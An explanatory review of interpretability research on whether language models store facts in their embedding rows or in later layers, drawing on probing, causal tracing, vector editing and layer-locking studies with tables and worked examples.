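Barenholtz describes two explanations for Llama's lead over static vectors. One is that it could come from richer word associations, learned from more text and adapted to context. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names occur near similar words. Even in GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", those of western places to American universities such as Purdue, and those of southern places to "dengue". Many such associations together give a rough location, even though none of these words is a coordinate. The other explanation is that the layers build something like a map or timeline. Barenholtz doesn't rule this out, and argues only that decoding accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations.

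The two explanations may be closer than they appear. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that word associations can produce a map by themselves. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect compress a large table whose entry for two words i and j is approximately

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is how often the two occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose that for place names this entry depends only on the distance between the places. The vectors then vary in waves across the map. The strongest components are the slowest waves, such as one that rises from west to east, and the weaker ones alternate over shorter distances. A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate latitude and longitude.

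In this theory, the squared error is roughly proportional to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe can use and D is 1 for dates and 2 for places. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many components for dates but a hundred times as many for places. A probe with a limited set of components would therefore predict the right part of the world much more easily than the right part of a country, which fits Barenholtz's results for places.

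The argument doesn't require attention or an MLP, so an embedding table could contain such a map for names that are single tokens. But the table has to use the same row for every meaning of a token. Karkada and colleagues point to "May", which is both a month and a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the model's vectors for the months form an increasingly regular circle from layer to layer. Identifying which entity a name refers to brings the same kind of gain.

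Barenholtz notes, among other limits, that the study's largest model had 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims about world models concern larger ones. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, probed many model families on almost the same list of places and found that coordinates can be read even from tiny models, and more accurately from larger ones. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B, however, the published scores rise only from 0.881 to 0.911 for places and from 0.785 to 0.835 for historical figures. Larger models may still differ more on harder tests, such as held-out continents.

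Barenholtz didn't test whether changing the vectors would change the model's answers, but others have. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B at different values, which changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had appeared. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) which country a city is in, and edited the city's vector at layer 12. When the edit made the location read by a probe more accurate, the share of right answers rose by only 0.2 percentage points. When it made the location less accurate, the share fell by about 50 points, to almost zero.

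Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the location. The large drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 80 rounds of harmful edits could also have damaged other information in the vector. They report a control with random noise only for a separate country classifier, where the noise had no effect. In that classifier, moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered the score for Japan, but not enough to change the prediction. Both groups intervened in the middle of the network, so their experiments don't show whether a model uses the location or date that a probe can read from a name's embedding rows.

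## Could embedding rows hold the facts?

A model that correctly gives Angela Merkel's mother tongue must have stored it somewhere in its parameters, possibly in the embedding table. Theorists have described two ways to store such facts. In one, the embedding rows are arbitrary labels, and the attention and MLP weights link each label to its answers. In the other, the subject's row already contains the answers, and the weights only select the right one. Small transformers trained on artificial facts end up with the second arrangement when every subject has its own row, but in a pretrained language model most subjects don't have one.

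### Facts in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed the first arrangement. They give each input x a random vector e(x) of length 1 and each answer y a random vector u(y), and training never changes these vectors. To store that each x has the answer f(x), they add up one matrix per fact:

W = Σ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

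Multiplying W by Merkel's vector gives

W e(Merkel) = u(German) + Σ u(f(x)) (e(x) · e(Merkel))

where the sum now runs over everyone except Merkel. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each dot product is close to zero and the vector for German stands out from the noise. As the number of facts grows, so does the noise. Nichani and colleagues proved that a d × d matrix can store roughly d² facts if no two inputs share an answer, so the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. MLPs have about the same capacity per weight. No probe could read Merkel's mother tongue from e(Merkel), because that vector is random.

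One construction for recalling facts with a relation uses a one-layer transformer. Its attention finds the subject and relation among filler tokens and adds their vectors, and its MLP maps the sum to the answer. S subjects and R relations give SR facts, and the MLP needs roughly SR weights to store them. The attention weights can store the facts instead. No method can do much better, because recording SR randomly chosen answers takes at least SR log₂ D bits if each relation has D possible answers. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that ordinary training can reach the best possible capacity in some settings.

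### Facts in the rows

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a transformer can recall facts with far fewer attention and MLP weights if the embedding rows can be chosen to suit the facts. They assume N subjects and R relations, with the same N possible attributes for every relation. Each attribute has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, all +1 or −1. This length is enough to choose N codes such that the dot product of a code with itself is 6 log₂ N, and with any other code is at most 4.5 log₂ N.

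A subject's row consists of its R attribute codes, one after another, followed by a zero. The row for relation number j contains only zeros except for a final j. The length of a row is therefore

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

With 4,096 subjects, log₂ N is 12 and each code has 72 entries. For eight relations, d = 6 × 8 × 12 + 1 = 577. Doubling the number of subjects raises d only to 625.

A toy case with two relations shows how the model finds the answer. Here the codes have just two entries.

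| Row | Block 1 (mother tongue) | Block 2 (occupation) | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | +1, +1 (German) | −1, +1 (politician) | 0 |
| Pelé | +1, −1 (Portuguese) | −1, −1 (footballer) | 0 |
| "mother tongue" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| "occupation" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

For Merkel's mother tongue, attention adds her row to the relation's row, which gives (+1, +1, −1, +1, 1). The last entry, j, is the number of the block to read. For each block ℓ, the MLP computes a penalty of 2|j − ℓ|, which is 0 for block 1 and 2 for block 2. It then moves every entry towards zero by its block's penalty, stopping at zero. Block 1 stays the same and block 2 becomes (0, 0). Adding the blocks gives (+1, +1), the code for German. If the question is about her occupation, j is 2, block 1 becomes (0, 0), and the result is (−1, +1), the code for politician.

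This MLP contains no facts about Merkel, and it would also work for a subject added later if the new row had the same format. Its width only has to grow in proportion to R log₂ N. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, in which R attention heads, one per relation, do the selecting.

The facts still take up space. With 4,096 subjects and eight relations, the subjects' rows contain about 2.4 million numbers for 32,768 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar in the two arrangements. But the facts are now in a table from which the model retrieves only the rows it needs, instead of in weights it uses to process every token.

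### Which arrangement does training produce?

The theorem shows that suitable rows exist, but not that training would find them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies this with very simple facts about which items are neighbours in a network. The main network is a star, in which many separate chains of equal length start from a central item. In each training example, the model sees one item and has to name a neighbour.

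Weights that link random vectors could store all these facts. The models' vectors had about 400 entries, enough for roughly 400² = 160,000 links, and models of small networks learned the links this way when the researchers froze the embedding rows. But when training could change the rows, items on the same chain developed similar rows, even if they had never appeared together. This happened even when the models had learned only pairs of neighbours.

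The similarity made it easy to predict the first item of a chain from the last, which is otherwise hard. With random rows, this would take up to ten successive lookups, but with similar rows the model only has to find the central item's neighbour that most resembles the last item. After training on this task with 75% of the chains, the models got up to 100% right on the others, in networks of up to 50,000 items.

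Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't fully know why training produces organised rows rather than storing the links in the weights. Neither limited capacity nor ease of learning can explain it. In a small network, two training steps were enough to store the links in the weights, while the organised rows took about 100.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar comparison with several relations. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, assigning the attributes at random. One set of models learned its embedding rows, while the other kept them fixed at their random starting values and trained only the remaining weights.

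| | Learned rows | Frozen random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Row length that sufficed for 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth of the required length with N (8 relations) | in proportion to log N | in proportion to N or √N |
| Linear readout of the facts from the rows | nearly perfect | chance |
| Accuracy of the frozen MLP on new facts | substantial | near chance |

For 16 relations, the theorem's formula gives a row length of 1,153, so the trained models packed their facts much more tightly than the proof requires. The growth rates fit the two accounts well. With frozen rows, the weights have to store the facts. If the MLP's width was fixed, its number of weights grew in proportion to d, so d had to grow with N. If the width was 4d, the number of weights grew with d², so d only had to grow with √N. With learned rows, d only had to grow with log N, even when the MLP's width stayed at 64.

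### Why can a probe read random facts about new subjects?

A probe has no obvious way to predict random facts about subjects outside its training set, because the training subjects provide no clue to the answers. In these experiments, each attribute belongs to exactly one subject per relation, so the correct answer for a test subject never appears among the probe's training answers for that relation.

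But the test subjects are new only to the probe. The transformer has already learned their facts, and training has adjusted their rows accordingly. The probe only has to learn the format that all the rows share. In the toy case, a probe for mother tongue would learn to copy the first two entries and ignore the rest. It could learn this without seeing Merkel's row, and then read her row the same way.

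High accuracy on random facts is much stronger evidence of storage in the embedding row than the same accuracy on real facts. A probe can predict that Merkel speaks German because her surname sounds German, but it can't predict a random attribute from patterns in other subjects, so if it gets the answer right, the row must contain it.

Two further experiments tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. In the first, the researchers made the smallest change to a subject's vector that would make a probe for one relation read a different attribute. The model's answer for that relation usually changed to match, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. The researchers say in one place that they changed the subject's row and in another that they changed the vector after attention. The difference matters little here because attention in these models only averages the rows.

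In the other experiment, they froze the trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated rows that would encode those facts in the old format. The MLP had never been trained on these facts, yet the model answered many of the questions correctly. So all three claims hold in this small model: a probe can decode the facts at layer 0, the rows are enough to produce answers, and the model uses them.

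### What happens when the rows are too short?

Models with too little space also make different errors under the two arrangements. With 16 relations, Ravfogel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy and counted how often a wrong answer was another attribute of the same subject, such as "politician" for Merkel's mother tongue.

| Rows | Row length | Accuracy | Errors that are another attribute of the subject |
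|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

By chance, only 0.37% of errors would be of this kind. When the blocks of a row have to share space, the MLP can't separate them cleanly, so the result is a mixture. With learned rows of length 48, the model gave about 36% of its probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the subject's other attributes.

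Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that language models' factual errors, such as confusing one capital city with another, may have a similar origin. But that is the opposite kind of error, because the relation is right and the answer belongs to a different subject. In their own models, only about 3% of errors gave an answer that belonged to a subject with a similar row. Confusing capitals fits the other account at least as well. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer ignores the subject during one stage of training, when it would answer a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country. Mixing up a person's language and occupation may also be rare in practice because a question's wording usually makes clear what type of answer it needs, whereas in the synthetic task every attribute is a possible answer to every question.

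### From random facts to sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on English sentences expressing the same facts they had used to probe pretrained models. There were about 37,000 facts, each worded five ways. The model had 7.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 12,752 whole words. After training, it completed 99.4% of a large sample of these sentences with the right answer.

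The researchers then trained linear probes on vectors averaged over all the words in each name, and tested the probes on the 10% of subjects held out from training.

| Category | Hits@1, layer 0 | Hits@1, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Programming languages | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Buildings | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Films | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.52 |

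In pretrained models, the layers after the lookup make facts easier to read, but here the only block makes them harder to read. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to what the model has to predict at each position. In "Angela Merkel was born in the 20th century", the block's output at "Merkel" has to predict "was", so training doesn't push it to preserve her attributes in a form that a probe can read. Training pushes those attributes into her embedding rows because attention carries the rows to the position where the model predicts the answer, and each wrong answer there adjusts them.

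Some of the layer-0 score could still come from constant answers and from cues in the names. The version of the model with one token per full name largely rules out name cues, because in that version Angela Merkel shares no row with any other Angela. Its readout was still higher, at over 97%, so the rows must have contained a lot about individual entities.

Limited space in the block doesn't explain why the facts ended up in the rows. The model's input and output tables contain nearly 90% of its parameters, but its MLP has about 524,000 weights, or 14 per fact. By the reasoning of Nichani and colleagues, that could well be enough to store the facts. As in the star networks, training organised the rows even though there was probably an alternative.

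### Why is a pretrained model different?

The embedding table of Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million parameters, roughly a fifteenth of the model. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, cite an estimate that fully trained transformers store about two bits per parameter. If this applied to the table, each row could hold around 8,000 bits. Picking one language out of 100 takes less than seven bits, so a row would have space for hundreds of such facts.

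The problem with storing facts in embedding rows is that most subjects have no row of their own. They share rows with other names, as the Eiffel Tower and the Willis Tower share the row for "Tower".

Combining the rows linearly doesn't solve this. Suppose that John Smith and Mary Jones are doctors, while John Jones and Mary Smith are lawyers. If a linear probe reads the sum of the rows in a name, its score for each person is the score for the first name plus the score for the surname. The two doctors' scores then add up to

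John + Smith + Mary + Jones

and so do the two lawyers' scores. The probe therefore can't put both doctors above a threshold and both lawyers below it, whatever numbers the rows contain. Using the average instead of the sum makes no difference.

A more powerful reader could separate these four people, but the rows can hold only a little information about each full name. With 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, 2,000 rows have to cover a million possible full names. At 8,000 bits per row, that leaves 16 bits per full name, enough for two or three simple facts. Not every combination belongs to a real person, but many belong to several, and the rows also have to represent the tokens' other uses.

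Zhong and Andreas tested a similar idea. They trained small transformers to memorise a random answer for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. Each position had 512 possible numbers, so every number occurred in many pairs, much as a surname occurs in many full names. They trained one model normally. In the other, they trained only the input and output tables and left the attention and MLP weights at their random starting values.

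| | All parameters trained | Only the tables trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers memorised | 80.5% | 4.5% |
| Trainable parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits stored per trainable parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

The second model had fewer trainable parameters, and each stored only a seventh as much. The comparison puts the tables at somewhat of a disadvantage because the random blocks hadn't learned to combine or select anything. A trained selector like the one in the theorem might retrieve more from the same rows. Even so, the result fits the counting argument that shared rows are a poor place to store facts about particular combinations.

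Depth also affects where a model can store facts. A one-layer model can store a fact only in its tables or its single block. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, and by the later ones, attention has already combined the parts of a name. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in such models, the arrangement they found in the embedding rows may instead appear at intermediate layers. A middle layer's vector for Merkel could then contain her attributes in separate parts of the vector, ready for selection, even if her embedding rows don't.

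### When does a model attach facts to a name?

A model can also memorise a fact without linking it to the subject's name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They wrote short biographies of these people and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the texts. A name gives no hint of the attributes, because they chose them independently and at random, except for the city of work, which follows from the employer.

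In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order. The model learned to reproduce the texts almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to answer questions about half the people and asked it about the other half, it got only 9.7% right. A model trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in varying order, got 96.6% right.

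To find out why, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's last hidden layer just before the first fact in each biography, when the model had seen only the name and a few neutral words. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy reached nearly 100% only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had linked the employer to the preceding facts rather than to the person. After training on the varied biographies, probes for all six attributes were almost perfect from the first position.

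So facts can become readable at a name when training presents them in enough different ways. But Allen-Zhu and Li probed the last hidden layer, and their probes could also slightly adjust the embeddings, so their results don't show what the embedding rows contained. The rows probably didn't hold most of the facts, because GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens and the 100,000 people couldn't each have had their own row.

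Repeating the experiment at layer 0 would cleanly test whether embedding rows hold the facts in a model with ordinary tokens. Because the attributes are random, any accuracy above the constant baseline would have to come from what training stored in the rows.

### Can a model do without a learned table?

If embedding rows hold many of a model's facts, replacing those rows with meaningless vectors should damage its factual recall. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. One had an ordinary learned table, while the other four gave each of the 49,152 tokens a fixed 16-digit binary code, repeated 128 times to fill a vector of 2,048 numbers. The code identifies the token, but training can't store anything in it.

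| Test | Learned table | Four models with fixed codes |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 66.0% | 60.7–64.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 25.3% | 24.7–26.1% |

The models with fixed codes did a little worse on most tests but still learned a lot. Having fewer parameters doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because one of the four had an extra block that restored about two thirds of the missing parameters, and it still fell behind. However, each design had only one training run. In Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), a smaller study with three runs per design, the models with fixed codes predicted new text about as well as those with a learned table.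 The earlier *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) used fixed vectors based on images of the tokens' characters, and those models also learned to use language.

These results give little evidence about whether embedding rows hold facts. MMLU is the broadest test of knowledge in the table, but all five models scored about 25%, which is what guessing among its four options would give. ARC-Easy requires some knowledge, and the learned embedding table was ahead by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points on it. But its science questions also test reasoning and language, and they are very different from asking for a person's birthplace.

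Fixed codes also don't prevent a model from building token-specific vectors later, because its first MLP can act partly as a learned table, much as Pythia's does. If such a model recalled facts well, layer 0 would be dispensable, but a lookup in the first block could still matter.

A better test would ask both kinds of model simple factual questions and score single-token subjects separately from those whose names consist of common pieces. If learned rows store facts about individual subjects, fixed codes should lower accuracy more for the single-token subjects. If accuracy falls about equally for both groups, the learned table probably helps in some more general way.

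## What do the layers after the lookup add, and does recall survive without them?

In a pretrained model, the first blocks combine the tokens of a name and add attributes to the vector at its last token. Recall depends heavily on this step, and if a researcher holds the subject's vectors at their raw embeddings, the model can answer only a small minority of questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the subject's vectors are usually ready for recall after about six of the 32 blocks.

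### How a name gathers attributes

Geva and colleagues tracked subject enrichment in GPT-2 and GPT-J without training a probe. At each layer, they applied the output matrix to the vector at the last subject token, as if the model had to predict the next word from it, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Their attributes rate is the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words and very short tokens. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 25 include "Jr", "Sr" and "Clarence". By layer 35, they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

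| Vector | Attributes rate, GPT-2 | Attributes rate, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's embedding rows | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single embedding row in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Last subject token, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

A random list of tokens would score about 2%, since the paragraphs for each subject contain roughly 1,100 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The figures for the best single row overstate how well the embeddings do, because the best token in each name is chosen after scoring. Some of the hits are probably the subject's own name. Its words count as attributes because every paragraph has to mention the subject, and a token's row often scores highly for the same word or a spelling variant.

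However, the attributes rate only measures what the output matrix can decode directly, and the researchers note that this is a rough guide in early layers. A trained probe can detect information in another format, so the low rates for embedding rows are compatible with the much better layer-0 scores that Ravfogel and colleagues got from their probes.

To find out where the attributes come from, Geva and colleagues cancelled the output of either attention or the MLP at the last subject token, ten blocks at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2's 48 layers. The rate fell by about 88% without the early MLPs, but by less than 30% without attention.

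The final position still has to get the right attribute from the subject. In 68% of GPT-2's correct answers, at least one attention layer added to the final position a vector whose top token was the answer. The researchers call this extraction. When they gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's vectors, extraction happened up to 50% less often.

Attention may not always need the enriched vector. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights, applied to the embedding row of one of the name's tokens, put the answer in the top ten. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another maps "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". In such cases the row could serve as a key, and the head's weights would supply the answer. But the researchers analyzed only the weights, and in an ordinary run these heads receive the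 enriched vector instead of the row. Many of the pairs are also easy to guess from the name.

### Why does the model have to combine the parts of a name?

Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* posts trace how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Attention in blocks 0 and 1 copies the earlier parts of the name to its last token. The MLPs in blocks 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport. Much later, a few attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt, and one head in block 16 does most of the copying.

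The team built a linear readout from that head's weights. It picked the right one of three sports for 98% of the athletes at block 16, and for about 90% as early as block 6. When the team removed the text before the name and replaced the output of attention from block 2 onwards with its average, accuracy at block 6 was still 85%. Removing attention in either of the first two blocks had a catastrophic effect. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, so they are an easy group for the model.

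For athletes with two-token names, combining the tokens can be as simple as addition. The team could replace the first two blocks with the sum of two table entries, one for the first name and one for the surname, and the later MLPs still completed the recall with only a modest loss of accuracy.

The later layers have to do more than add table entries, because addition can't record a fact about a particular pairing of names, as the example of the doctors and lawyers showed. An example with numbers shows how an MLP solves this. Suppose Dario Fenn and Milo Holt play baseball, while Dario Holt and Milo Fenn play basketball. The first-name table has 0 for Dario and 1 for Milo, and the surname table has 0 for Fenn and 1 for Holt. Two neurons in an MLP receive the sum of a person's two entries. Neuron A outputs the sum. Neuron B outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't.

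| Athlete | Sport | Sum | A | B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Fenn | baseball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dario Holt | basketball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Milo Fenn | basketball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Milo Holt | baseball | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This is an exclusive-or pattern, because an athlete plays basketball if exactly one of the names Milo and Holt is present. No cutoff on the sum separates the two sports, because the basketball players' sums lie between those of the baseball players. Other table entries wouldn't help either. With the neurons, a cutoff of 0.5 on A − 2B classifies all four athletes correctly, because neuron B responds to Milo and Holt together but to neither name alone.

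Nanda and colleagues point out that a model that links Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball shouldn't also link someone called Michael Duncan to it. They tested whether Pythia has neurons that each respond to certain names and directly write every known fact about the person. They found evidence against this, because the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly differed from those that mattered for another, and later MLPs built on the output of earlier ones.

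The team never worked out how these MLPs map a name to a sport. It recommends treating roughly the first 10–20% of layers as a "multi-token embedding", a large table with an entry for each known name. In this sense recall may well be a lookup, but the key is the whole name, and the model needs several blocks to produce the entry.

### Where does the lookup end?

Pythia's first MLP acts as a second lookup table, so Google DeepMind's team adds the MLP's output to the surname's embedding row and treats the sum as an effective embedding. If this MLP counts as part of the lookup, a probe at layer 0 may underestimate what can be read from the lookup.

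The extension doesn't solve the problem of shared names, because the second table still has one entry per token. When attention adds up the extended embeddings of Milo and Holt, a linear readout again fails on the exclusive-or pattern.

In GPT-2 and Llama, the extended embedding is only an approximation, because attention runs before the MLP in each block. The first MLP therefore receives the token's embedding mixed with information from earlier tokens.

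Even in Pythia, attention has a clear effect on the vector after the first block. In another post, Google DeepMind's team compared each token's vector in the full text with its vector after cutting most of the preceding text. Just after the first block, keeping the last five tokens preserved the vectors much better than keeping only the current one. Researchers could measure the second table alone by probing the embedding row plus the first MLP's output, without attention's contribution.

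### Which layers can a linear map read?

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived a linear map from the model's own computation. For each relation, they calculated how small changes in the subject's vector s would change the final vector, from which the model predicts the answer. Averaging over eight examples gave a matrix W and a constant b, and they approximated the model's computation by

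βWs + b

where β is a scaling factor. They measured faithfulness, which is how often this formula and the full model agree on the first token of the answer for other subjects.

In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.59 over 47 relations, with s taken from a suitable layer for each relation. The formula still scored 0.17 with β set to zero, which makes it give the same answer for every subject. When the researchers applied the method to the subject's embedding, faithfulness was low. They conclude that word identity can't explain their results and that the early layers matter.

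This is weaker evidence about what the embedding rows contain than it seems, because the map only describes how the model responds to small changes in a vector. At layer 0, those changes still pass through every block, so a linear approximation is likely to be poor even if the row contains the answer. A probe trained on hundreds of subjects can detect information that this map misses.

The map also works less well in late layers. For the sport a person plays, it was reliable from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then its faithfulness dropped sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. When they changed the prompt so that the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why facts in their one-block model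 became harder to read after the block.

Hernandez and colleagues also showed that the model uses the information the map reads. They inverted the map to calculate a change to Miles Davis's vector that would make his instrument the guitar. After this edit, GPT-J wrote "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Across relations, such edits produced the intended answer about 81% of the time. But they edited vectors after enrichment had begun, so this doesn't show that the model uses the same information at layer 0.

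The method works poorly for some relations at every layer. No linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness for company CEOs, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father.

They could predict much of this spread without using the relation. They put each subject in a prompt of the form "Russia is known for", applied a linear readout to the subject's vector, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Over 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A country's capital is prominent among the things a model associates with the country, while a person's father rarely comes up. The exceptions partly reflect the scoring. For the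 university a person attended, the first token of the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which makes the relation look easier than it is.

Like Ravfogel and colleagues, Rohweder and colleagues suggest that in pretrained models, the arrangement small models learn in their embedding rows may appear in the subject's vector after enrichment.

### Damaging the name and repairing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to a name's embeddings, restores one vector at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. Saynova and colleagues later used this method to compare recall with guesses.

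Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token in layers near 15 recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs at the same token recovered at most 1.6.

In a further experiment, the researchers restored an early vector at one of the subject's tokens but kept the later MLPs at that position damaged. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then lost its effect, so a clean early vector at the last subject token was useful mainly as input to the MLPs above it. However, the other tokens of the name remained noisy, so the experiment didn't test whether clean embedding rows for the whole name would have been enough.

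Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, but this doesn't hold equally for all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token.

### Freezing the subject's vectors

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how much processing the subject needs. They selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that the model completed correctly with a single token. Their basic operation, called locking, takes the subject's vectors at one layer and feeds them to all later blocks, replacing the vectors those blocks would normally receive at the subject's positions. The rest of the prompt runs as usual.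 For each prompt, they found the earliest layer at which the model still gave its original answer after locking.

Some blocks before that layer may be unnecessary, so they also search for a minimal path, a set of blocks from which none can be dropped without changing the answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first run the same prompt with Bill Gates. They then feed Merkel's embeddings into a later block and give the skipped blocks Gates's vectors. If the answer is still "German", the skipped blocks are unnecessary, but if it changes to "English", the jump was too long. In their illustration, a jump from the embeddings to block 5 fails, but one to block 4 works. The search then continues from block 4, always taking the longest jump that preserves the answer.

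| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Earliest layer that works when locked (average) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Length of the minimal path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one block | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Last layer of the alternative path (average) | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of the alternative path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

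The path lengths imply that the first block is number 0, so the subject is ready after an average of 5.6 blocks in Llama and 9.0 in Qwen. Some prompts needed about 15 or even 20. In Llama, blocks 0 to 4.6 make 5.6 blocks. Adding 1 for the embedding and subtracting the 0.7 blocks that paths skip on average gives 5.9, which matches the table.

The most important number for judging whether layer 0 is sufficient is the share of prompts for which the locked embedding is enough. Hochman and colleagues plot the distribution of layers but don't state this share. They do report that the overwhelming majority of paths are longer than 2, meaning they include the embedding and at least two blocks. So the prompts that need only the embedding, together with those that need just one block, are a small minority.

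The researchers found the alternative paths by letting the search run past the layer where the subject was originally ready. These paths were longer and made much bigger jumps. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path worked with the end of another. So the same fact can reach the subject's vector through different blocks, which makes it hard to say that any one block stores it.

The depth of these alternatives depends on the method. When the researchers gave the skipped blocks a copy of the subject's own earlier vector instead of Gates's, the original paths hardly changed, but the alternatives ended about three to four layers later. It's unclear whether the model ever uses the alternatives in an ordinary run, where nothing forces it to skip the early blocks.

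### What do later positions take from the raw rows?

A block on the path can contribute by transforming the subject's own vectors or by passing information about the subject to later positions through attention. To distinguish these, Hochman and colleagues gave a block the other subject's vectors as input, but restored its correct output at the subject's positions. In the Merkel example, the later positions then receive information about Gates from this block, while Merkel's own vectors continue unchanged.

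In about 15% of paths, the answer depended on later positions receiving the correct information at layer 0. Layer 0 here is the first block, whose attention reads the raw embedding rows. The researchers hadn't expected this, because they assumed the model wouldn't have computed the attribute yet.

The result is direct evidence that pretrained models sometimes use the name's rows for more than enriching the subject. But it doesn't show what the later positions take from those rows. They could take a trace of "German" from Merkel's row. They could equally take the fact that the subject is a person, or the identity of the name's tokens, which later MLPs could use to look up the answer.

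### What would a locked embedding prove?

If the model still answered "German" with Merkel's vectors locked at the embedding, that would show that it can do without enrichment at the subject's positions, but not that the embedding rows contain the fact. All the blocks would still run at "is", the final position, where attention can collect the rows for Angela and Merkel, and the MLPs can combine them and retrieve the language. Popovič and Färber summarise research which found that retrieval takes place partly at the relation and at the last position.

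The attention heads that map "iPod" to "Apple" could also produce a correct answer from a raw embedding row. Some correct answers would be guesses, since Saynova and colleagues found that many CounterFact facts contain a cue to the answer.

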